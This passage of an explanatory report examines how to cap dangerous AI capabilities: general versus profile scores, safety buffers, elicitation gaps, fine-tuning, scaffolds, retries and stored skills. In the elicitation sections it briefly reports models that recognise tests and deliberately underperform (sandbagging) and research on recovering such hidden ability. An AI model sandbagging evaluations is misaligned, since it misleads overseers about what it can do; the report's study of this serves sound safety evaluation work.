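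A developer can also lower one ability on purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. As The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of the test it failed. A general index could easily fail to reflect this change, particularly if it included no hacking tests.

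The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot's other improvements seem to have raised hacking ability far more than removing the material lowered it. Even when general progress is the main influence on a dangerous ability, other factors can still change that ability enough to matter to an operator.

### Capability profiles

The alternative to one number is a capability profile, a list of separate ability levels. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* builds such a profile by splitting the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only benchmarks from one field. A model with 155 points overall and 160 in mathematics does about as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 overall. At the frontier's recent pace, those five points are about four months of progress.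 The cybersecurity version also adds benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

Which model ranks first can depend on what is tested. Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics, but below it in software engineering. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis (2026), scored the two models equally as coding agents, so the ranking depends on the tests even within software engineering. An upgrade can also improve a model overall while making it worse at something. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at long knowledge-work tasks overall, but worse at presenting the results.

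The differences between leading all-round models are often small. Claude models have tended to do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than expected from their general scores, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). But for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score. Specialised models are a bigger problem for a limiter. Epoch AI warns that they may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

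Some abilities barely show up in a general score. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to find the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. Puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with an average of standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for the exact figure to mean much, but it is far below the correlations between the standard benchmarks themselves.

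It is also hard to compare models with people on a single scale. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can be right for both kinds of test. One extension of Epoch's index therefore has four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores more accurately than a single axis does.

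Estimating more axes requires more data, however. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and at first different runs of the program produced different axes. The researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. A profile gives an operator more detail, but each number in it may be less certain than the single score it replaces.

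ADeLe (annotated demand levels) instead starts by rating every task on 18 scales, each for one kind of demand, such as reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This follows the logic of item response theory, but with separate scales in place of a single measure of difficulty.

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task's demands on those scales are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model only reaches level 2. Comparing averages would suggest that it succeeds, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

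The ADeLe Team objects that an aggregate score assumes a system will face the same conditions in use as in testing, which is unrealistic for a general-purpose system. A profile of the system's abilities can help predict performance on an unfamiliar task, as long as someone can rate the task's demands. It could also help a limiter, because an operator could rate the demands of a dangerous task and compare them with the agent's abilities without having the agent carry it out.

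### Four abilities under one cap

Suppose an agent has four abilities, each of which becomes dangerous above 1, and the operator limits their sum. To rule out every danger, the operator must cap the sum at 1, because one ability might account for all of it. But this cap forbids an agent with abilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), none of which is dangerous. Raising the cap to 2 allows that agent, but it also allows (2, 0, 0, 0), where one ability is at twice the safe limit.

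If every combination of levels were equally common, a cap of 1 would allow only one in 24 of the safe combinations. A cap of 2 would allow half of them, but a quarter of the combinations it allowed would be dangerous.

Changing the weights doesn't help. Suppose the operator uses a weighted sum with a cap of 1. To exclude every agent that has an ability above 1, each weight must be at least 1. The agent with four abilities of 0.5 then scores at least 2, so it still exceeds the cap.

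A limit on a general index works better the more closely the dangerous abilities correlate with the index. If the four abilities were always equal, for example, a cap of 4 on their sum would be the same as a cap of 1 on each. The limit fails for systems that are unusually good at one thing.

The limit can still be a single number. The operator could use the smallest remaining margin,

h = min(1 − a₁, 1 − a₂, 1 − a₃, 1 − a₄),

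where a₁ to a₄ are the abilities. This is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and −1 for (2, 0, 0, 0), so it is negative exactly when something is dangerous. A safety filter could in principle restrict how fast h falls, as it would for a robot near a wall.

Using the smallest margin also avoids some misleading comparisons between sums. An agent with abilities (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a sum of 1.2, well below the 2 of the agent with four abilities of 0.5. But the first agent's smallest margin is only 0.1, so a tool that adds 0.2 to its strongest ability would make it dangerous.

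To calculate h, however, the operator has to measure all four abilities, so it takes as much testing as a profile. If there is a fifth dangerous ability that nobody has thought to measure, h will not reflect it.

### Universal intelligence

It would be convenient if theory could supply the right weights for a single score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines an agent's intelligence as its weighted performance across all computable environments:

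Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can apply the measure exactly.

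The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this choice can change the ranking completely. For any agent that a computer could run, there is a language under which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Choosing the language therefore matters as much as choosing the weights directly, though its effect is harder to see.

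Even with an agreed language, a cap on Υ would have the same weakness as a cap on a sum. An environment whose shortest description takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent could go from useless to perfect in that environment and raise its score by only about a millionth. That might be fine for a definition of general intelligence, but it would be a serious problem for a cap if the environment were a laboratory for making pathogens.

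### The buffer a general score needs

An operator who can't measure each dangerous ability could limit a general score and leave a buffer for what the score doesn't capture. Suppose a general factor explains 80% of the variance in hacking ability across models. The residual accounts for the other 20%, so its standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, times that of hacking ability.

If the residuals follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are below 1.645 standard deviations. The operator therefore needs a buffer of 1.645 × 0.45, or about 0.74 standard deviations of hacking ability. The limit has to be low enough that the hacking ability predicted from the general score is at least that far below the dangerous level.

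With ten dangerous abilities, the operator wants 95% confidence that none is over its limit. If the residuals are independent, each ability must have a 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5%, chance of being within its limit. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.57 and the buffer to about 1.15 standard deviations.

| Variance the factor explains | Buffer for one ability | Buffer for ten abilities |
|---|---|---|
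| 90% | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| 66% | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.82 |

The 66% row matches the average that Ilić and Gignac found, and the 50% row is close to the share in Epoch's component analysis. Hacking and biology could follow the general factor more or less closely than an average benchmark does, so neither row is an estimate for them. If one standard deviation equalled 10 points on Epoch's index, a buffer of 1.15 standard deviations would be 11.5 points, or about ten months of progress at the frontier. The operator would have to give up that much general capability to rule out a specialised danger that most systems don't have.

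The buffer also looks smaller than it is when the standard deviation is calculated across models released over many years. In the example with coding and biology, release date explained 80% of the variance in each skill, so the buffer for one skill is again 0.74 standard deviations. But among models released on the same day, the standard deviation is less than half as large, so the same buffer is about 1.64 standard deviations. A limit on the general factor would then in effect limit how new a model could be, without separating dangerous models from safe ones of the same age.

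The assumption of normal residuals is also doubtful. Zhu predicted scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, from three factors, which explained 88% of the variation. A typical error was therefore about 0.35 standard deviations, but one configuration of Grok 4.3 beat its prediction by 1.14. If the errors were normal, only about one configuration in 2,000 would beat its prediction by that much, and Zhu had 96. One outlier is weak evidence, but the buffer is meant to catch systems that perform unexpectedly well.

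The 95% figure applies to a model picked without regard to hacking, but people usually choose models because they are good at something. Suppose a company wants a security tool and, from 20 models with the same general score, chooses the one that is best at hacking. With normal residuals and a factor that explains 80% of the variance, that model's hacking ability will on average be about 0.84 standard deviations above the prediction, which is more than the buffer of 0.74. A limit on general capability would give developers another reason to specialise, since a specialised model could do more of its job within the limit.

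### Dangers that need several abilities

Limits on each ability can also miss a danger that needs several abilities at moderate levels. Suppose an attack requires scores above 0.6 in both hacking and long-term planning. An agent that scores 0.9 in hacking and 0.5 in planning can't carry it out, while an agent that scores 0.7 in both can. Both agents' scores add up to 1.4, and both agents would pass a limit of 1 on each ability.

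The operator can still calculate an exact margin by subtracting the agent's level from the required level for each ability the attack needs, then taking the largest result. For (0.9, 0.5), the differences are −0.3 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.1. For (0.7, 0.7), both are −0.1, so the margin is negative. If there are several dangers, the operator calculates a margin for each and uses the smallest.

The same calculation works with ADeLe's levels. If the task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) were dangerous, the agent with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) would have a margin of two levels, because its second ability would have to rise from 2 to 4. The operator could prevent this danger by keeping that ability below 4 while letting the other three improve freely. This is an advantage of profiles, since a limit on a general score would restrict all four.

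A danger that needs several abilities can also appear suddenly. Suppose an attack has three stages that each rely on a different ability, and the agent's chances of success at them are 90%, 90% and 20%. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 16% of the time. Raising the weakest chance to 80% increases that to about 65%. A gain of 60 percentage points on one of ten equally weighted tests raises the average score by only 6 points.

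The four-axis extension of Epoch's index adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. This makes it a poor fit for tasks that need several abilities at once. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires all of its abilities, but the program failed to settle on an answer.

Choosing the thresholds would be difficult even with perfect measurements, because ADeLe's 18 scales alone allow 153 pairs of abilities and 816 sets of three.

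## Why a measured score is a lower bound on capability

Suppose an evaluator gives the research agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to break in. If the agent succeeds, it has the ability, at least for programs like that one, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, a software crash or too few attempts rather than a lack of ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, lists software bugs and under-elicitation (too little effort to get the agent to perform well) as limitations of the pass rates evaluators usually report.

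A success can also mislead, if the agent cheated or saw the answer during training. Evaluators can check the record of the run for cheating and keep their test answers private. Once they have ruled out both problems, the score is a lower bound, because the agent can do at least this much. An operator who sets a limit on capability, however, needs an upper bound to know that the agent can't exceed the limit.

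More attempts help only partly. If the agent fails ten independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 26%. After 300 failures, the figure is 1%. But this bound applies only to the prompt and tools in the test. The same agent might succeed most of the time with a better prompt, and repeating the test with the old one would not reveal this.

### The elicitation gap

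For a fixed model with fixed access, the elicitation gap is the best result that any allowed method could get, minus the result the evaluators got:

gap = max over m in M of S(m) − S(m₀)

Here M is the set of allowed methods, such as prompts, scaffolds and numbers of attempts. S(m) is the system's score under method m, and m₀ is the method the evaluators used.

Suppose the agent scored 80 in testing but could have scored 90 with a better prompt, and the limit is 100. The operator believes the margin is 20, but it is 10. With α = 0.2, the barrier rule therefore permits a rise of 4 points instead of 2. If someone publishes the better prompt a month later, the operator's reading jumps from 80 to 90, although the agent's capability hasn't changed. A safety filter can't prevent this jump, because the filter limits real increases in capability and the jump only corrects an old reading.

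Measurement noise can raise or lower a score, so averaging over more runs reduces the noise. Under-elicitation, which is when a test fails to draw out everything a system can do, only lowers the score, and repeating the same test reproduces the same shortfall. A system that recognises a test may also do less than it can, which lowers the score further.

Nobody can try every method in M, so a measured gap is itself only a lower bound on the true gap. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes elicitation as enlarging an inner region of observed capability and proposes reporting the distance from that region to an outer boundary. A limiter needs the outer boundary, but successful tests only enlarge the inner region.

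### How large the measured gaps are

METR (2024) compared the gains from better elicitation with the gains from a newer model. On 195 agent tasks, GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time before post-training. With the same simple scaffold, OpenAI's later training raised this to 30% by the June 2023 version. METR got about as large an improvement by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

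METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much capability once a developer has trained a model competently as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The size of the first gain is also uncertain, because METR spent only a day or two prompting the pretrained model.

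More recent measurements of the gain from improving a model's set-up vary widely. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the set-up of one leading model for hacking tasks. With the same base model and token limits, the success rate rose by 9.8 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed. Part of the gain came from better tools rather than better elicitation. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the institute found that the best public scaffolds improved success by almost 40% over a simple one in late 2024. The difference has since shrunk, but possibly only because the best models had few unsolved problems left.

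In a larger comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold, ReAct, was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before acting.

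On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. The simple loop also had different tools from the other scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference.

Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds at the harder level, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. At the easier level, Opus did best with the simple loop, so an evaluator can't find the best scaffold once and reuse it everywhere. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so even the best results may be well below what these models can do.

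METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides evidence that METR had not been underestimating models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

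This is reassuring about METR's time horizons for those two models, but less informative about what a determined team could achieve, because both products are mainly for working with a person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help, even though no user was present.

Evaluators also sometimes accept a gap on purpose. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives each model only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, although the institute knows this will understate what the model can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved one of the six longest tasks on every attempt without the cap, but not on every attempt with it. Capped scores are useful for following a trend because the conditions stay the same, but they are a poor basis for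 estimating the most a model can do. In later work, the institute recommends plotting the score against the computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score isn't a ceiling.

### Missing test conditions

An operator who relies on published scores often can't tell how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test.

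The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best available on Epoch's index. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.5 points, so the larger figure depends heavily on estimated dates. Both figures reflect only the choice of model, and any shortfall from poor elicitation would add to them.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls can compound. If nine features of a set-up each retain 95% of a system's capability, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. This assumes that the shortfalls are independent, but in practice a strength in one part of the set-up can make up for a weakness in another. Their audit also summarises METR's 2024 experiment as showing that elicitation matters much more than model version, a stronger conclusion than METR's results support.

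### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Prompts and scaffolds don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) does. Fine-tuning can help a model show abilities it already has, or teach it new ones. Anyone setting a capability limit has to treat these two effects differently.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a standard result about reinforcement learning. If training rewards good answers but also penalises moving far from the original model, the ideal outcome is

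q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) is that probability after training. R(y) is the reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the model was right 1% of the time before training, it is right about 60% of the time afterward. If its chance was one in a trillion, it rises to about one in seven billion, which is still too low to be useful.

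If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, someone who can recognise a correct answer has a 95% chance of getting one within 300 attempts. If training then raises the success rate to 60%, the jump looks like a new skill on a benchmark, even though the old model could already produce the answer. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce its accessible support. Training is called elicitation when it makes those behaviours more reliable and creation when it adds to the set.

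A behaviour can fall into one of four cases. The model may already produce it reliably, or only rarely. The model may be able to reach it only through a series of unlikely steps, long planning or the use of tools. Finally, the behaviour may be out of reach. The name of the training method doesn't determine which case applies. For instance, fine-tuning a model on examples from a stronger one can create an ability, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen one the model already had.

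The line between eliciting abilities and creating them determines what belongs in M. If M included unlimited training, almost any model would exceed the limit, since enough training could make it much better. But excluding all training would miss abilities that a little fine-tuning could elicit. A sensible rule is to count from the start any abilities that can be elicited, and to treat a model with newly created abilities as a new system that needs a new evaluation.

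Applying that rule still requires setting a computing budget, because a behaviour with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten attempts but a 63% chance in a thousand. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the model, how people sample from it and the computing budget, and they offer no single way to estimate it. Two operators with the same model but different budgets could therefore reasonably disagree about which behaviours count as accessible.

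### Getting closer to an upper bound

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task, or on something close to it, is the most direct way to narrow the gap between a model's measured score and its capability. There is some evidence that this works even when a model holds back. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that fine-tuning recovers ability in models that researchers built to underperform on tests. But a shortfall that researchers created may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

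Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that fine-tuning gives an upper bound on capability only if three conditions hold: any underperformance on the test also occurs on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it, and training then removes it. Each condition can fail. For example, if there are only a few training tasks, the model may underperform only on tasks that training didn't cover.

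Training an agent to imitate human examples may also make it worse, since agents can work differently from people. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

A score can also overstate what the original model could do. If evaluators fine-tune it on tasks too similar to the test, they may create the ability they were looking for. An operator of a limiter may prefer this error to an underestimate, but it means giving up useful capability to guard against an ability the deployed system doesn't have.

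Another approach is to hire experts to get as much out of the system as they can. Redwood Research treats such a team as a stand-in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team has more skill and labour than those people, its best result should be at least as good as theirs. A hundred full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for terrorists working alone, but not for everyone working on AI, whose prompts and scaffolds keep improving after the test. Redwood therefore suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and testing again in each. This works only while the developer keeps the model secure, because a developer can't restrict a copy that someone else already has.

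*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly says evaluators should base the amount of effort they make on what realistic adversaries could do. It recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. It also advises evaluators to separate problems that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt, from real limits on what the model can do.

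Even specialists find it difficult to elicit a model's full capability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute gave its researchers a checklist covering baselines, pilot studies and prompt design, and has them share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The institute still warns in its trends report that it may underestimate the upper limit of what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build a custom scaffold. An operator with one research agent and a small budget is unlikely to do better.

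### Planning for later improvements

Evaluators can also extrapolate from earlier tests. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves outside human control. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reported an improvement in line with the trend, with a time horizon of 162 minutes and an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The earlier judgement held in that case, but it depended on someone checking that there had been no important change in the model's architecture, training incentives or access.

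AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, can account for later improvements in elicitation techniques in two main ways. The Frontier Model Forum describes leaving room for these improvements when judging a result, and treating the result as valid only for a limited time. Developers can set a date for reassessment based on how fast they expect techniques to improve. With an expiry date, they only need to forecast how much could change before the next test, rather than the full gain.

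In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and that better scaffolding can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion in that area would have scored only 39%. These scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has committed to in its framework.

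### How much history can justify a number

A safety margin is an amount B that the operator adds to the measured score. It works if the true capability is no higher than the score plus B. In the earlier example, a margin of 10 would have just covered the difference between 80 and 90. An operator who chooses B in advance assumes that the next gap between score and capability will resemble past ones, on the same scale and for a similar amount of elicitation effort.

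A strong version of that assumption is that the next gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking among n earlier gaps. The chance that it is larger than all of them is then 1/(n + 1). An operator who sets B to the largest of 19 past gaps therefore has a 5% chance of setting it too low. With five past gaps, the chance is about 17%.

Starace's experiment gives five gaps, which at the harder level were 6, 10, 14, 17 and 20 percentage points when faulty runs are counted as failures. If the five models were independent cases, another model would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding a margin of 20 points. However, three of the models come from Anthropic, and Starace found that the benefit of one scaffold depended on the model family, so these are fewer than five independent cases. The gaps also depend on how faulty runs are treated. Leaving them out raises Opus's gap from 14 to 28 points,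 which exceeds the margin.

Some of the errors make the gaps too large. Starace subtracts the worst scaffold's result from the best one's, so chance would produce a gap even if all three scaffolds were equally good. An evaluator who already uses a good scaffold also has less to gain than one who uses the worst. But the gap could also be too small, because Starace tried only three scaffolds and a better one might exist. Measured gaps include only the improvements people found, so a margin based on past gaps will be too small if everyone missed the same one.

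Percentage points are also hard to convert into the units of a general limit, because the conversion depends on the benchmark's slope. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62.2% on a version of SWE-bench. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses, this is a rise of about 1.2 in α(C − D), where α is the slope. The operator would need a margin of 6 index points if the slope were 0.2 per point, or 12 if it were 0.1.

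Gains made after training could also be measured in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some of these improvements raised performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict later gains in this unit for use in risk assessments, but they describe much of the work as guesswork. A 5-fold gain would require a very different margin from a 20-fold gain, and a limiter would still need to convert training compute into capability.

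The evidence justifies a margin above zero and suggests a rough size for it when the models, tasks and scaffolds are similar to those already studied. It doesn't support a precise probability that a system will stay below its limit. The operator would also have to record the margin's expiry date and the methods and computing budget behind it. Tools or computing power added after the test need a separate allowance, because they change the capability itself as well as the estimate.

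## How tools, scaffolds, memory and computing power change capability in use

Suppose someone asks the research agent whether a website is online, and the site is down half the time. On Monday, when the agent can only read and write text, it is right half the time no matter how long it reasons. On Wednesday, with the same weights, it can load the page and is nearly always right.

*LLM Capability Limits* proves more generally that if two situations look the same to a system but call for opposite answers, no amount of reasoning will raise its average accuracy across the two above half. Extra computing power brings a system closer to the best it can do with the information, tools and permissions it already has. New information, tools or permissions change that limit, sometimes in a single step.

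### Tools

A language model works through a long calculation one token at a time, and one error can make the answer wrong. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes all of them correctly only about 37% of the time. With a code interpreter, the model only has to write a correct program, and the computer carries out the steps.

How much a tool helps depends heavily on the task. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at mathematics, factual questions and questions about dates. Its translation did not improve significantly, even though it had a translator. Tom Davidson and colleagues collected these results in a 2023 Epoch AI study of ways to improve a model after training.

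Tools can also remove errors that the best models still make. In a case study that Anthropic describes, researchers asked several AI agents to fetch genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers added a program that retrieves the data by fixed rules, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

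Other tools let a system act outside the computer. In an experiment that Epoch AI reviewed, researchers connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot, and the resulting agent synthesised several substances. A model that can only write text can't do this, so the gain can't be measured as an improvement on an earlier score.

Specialised software can extend a system in a similar way. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic gave Claude established protein-design programs, about 16,000 words of instructions and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Claude used them to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. The result reflects the capability of the whole set-up, because Claude coordinated other programs rather than doing all the biological modelling itself.

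### Scaffolds

A scaffold adds steps that a model would not take in a single answer. For a programming task, it might prompt the model for a plan and then for code, run tests, and return the errors to the model with a prompt for a new version.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that explores a tree of partial solutions. At each of up to eight stages, it prompts the model for five candidates and a critique of each, so one programming problem can take 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls to the model. Epoch AI notes that GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems, although GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computing power to train.

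In theory, a model may need its scaffold because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. Some problems, such as finding whether a route connects two points in a network, are thought to need more successive steps as they get bigger. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold carrying out such a search can solve problems that a model cannot solve if it reasons only briefly.

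The paper also tests whether a model can learn to work without the scaffold. Models trained to do so still performed worse than scaffolded models of the same size, but using a larger model, longer reasoning or a simpler scaffold narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines scaffolds that AI models built for weaker models. Almost all the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini made sure that a program could read the model's answer and turned off random variation in its output. Many also handled each benchmark differently and made the model reason step by step. These simple techniques mostly stop the model from losing marks for avoidable reasons, so part of a scaffold's gain may only reflect under-elicitation in the earlier test.

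### Repeated attempts

Retrying is the simplest thing a scaffold can do, and its effect is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) can look nearly useless in a single test, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (n = 50) is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This requires the attempts to be independent, and a person or program has to recognise the successful one.

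Attempts are often not independent. If the 5% is an average across tasks, the agent might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest. It would then still solve only 5% of the tasks with fifty attempts at each. If it instead had a 10% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the others, it would solve about 50% of them with fifty attempts at each.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers in each run. On three of the five benchmarks, 92% to 100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, even though it had attempts left.

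It can also be hard to recognise success. If the agent can't tell right answers from wrong ones and has to pick one of its 50 at random, its chance of being right is still 5%. Suppose it has a check that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 2.5 right answers and about 2.4 wrong ones will pass, so if the agent picks at random from those, it submits a right answer only about half the time.

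On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting models answer repeatedly raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and by 9.3 points without that feedback. Even the smaller figure is a generous estimate of the gain in use, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, whereas a user would have to know which one to trust.

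For some dangerous tasks, the world provides the check. For instance, an agent that is guessing a password finds out immediately when one works.

### Memory and stored skills

Attempts can also help an agent with later tasks if it keeps what it learned. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of stored skills, distinguishes memories, which record what happened, from skills, which are procedures the agent can reuse. A skill specifies when to use it, what steps to take, when to stop, and the name and inputs for calling it.

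*Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds up such skills while a coding agent works. The software logs what the agent tries and whether it works. It turns useful findings into small programs or written advice, checks that each new program compiles and isn't a duplicate, and loads whatever is relevant for the next task. The table shows the share of 30 software repair tasks that each of three models solved.

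| Model | Without Phronix | Phronix, empty store | Phronix, filled store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 74% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 88% | 89% |

With a filled memory store, solve rates rose from 27–65% to 87–91%, but these runs repeated the same 30 tasks that had filled the store. The result is good evidence that an agent can become reliable at recurring work, and much weaker evidence about new work.

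The runs that began with an empty store are a better guide to new tasks. However, Phronix could make up to five attempts at each task, whereas the figures without it come from a single attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard, five independent attempts and a reliable check would raise GPT-5.4's score from 29% to about 82% without any stored skills. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so retrying would help less than that, but it could still account for much of the gain.

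Skills that agents write for themselves have also done badly. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, on which curated skills raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while self-generated ones lowered them by 1.3 points. Some of the self-generated skills contained wrong or overly specific advice. Overly specific advice is less of a problem when exactly the same task is repeated, which may be one reason Phronix did so well on the repeated tasks.

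Stored skills pose a problem for operators because they can accumulate without anyone's approval. In one pass through the 30 tasks, Phronix created between 229 and 924 skills and tools, depending on the model, without being told to remember anything. If these help with other tasks, the agent's capability gradually increases as it works.

Capability could also jump if someone copied a filled memory store into a new deployment. Devarajan and colleagues suggest filling a store with an expensive model and then using it with a cheap one, though they haven't measured how well this works across model families.

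Storing more skills does not always make a system better. In Phronix, the descriptions of about 1,150 learned tools took up about 95,000 tokens in every request. When there are more than 64 learned tools, Phronix therefore provides access to them through two general-purpose tools. *LLM Capability Limits* proves that an upgrade can expand what a system could do with unlimited resources while making it worse at some tasks within a fixed budget.

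### More computing power

On Thursday, the operator allowed the research agent ten times as much computing time. Scores often grow roughly with the logarithm of inference compute:

score ≈ a + b·log₁₀(compute)

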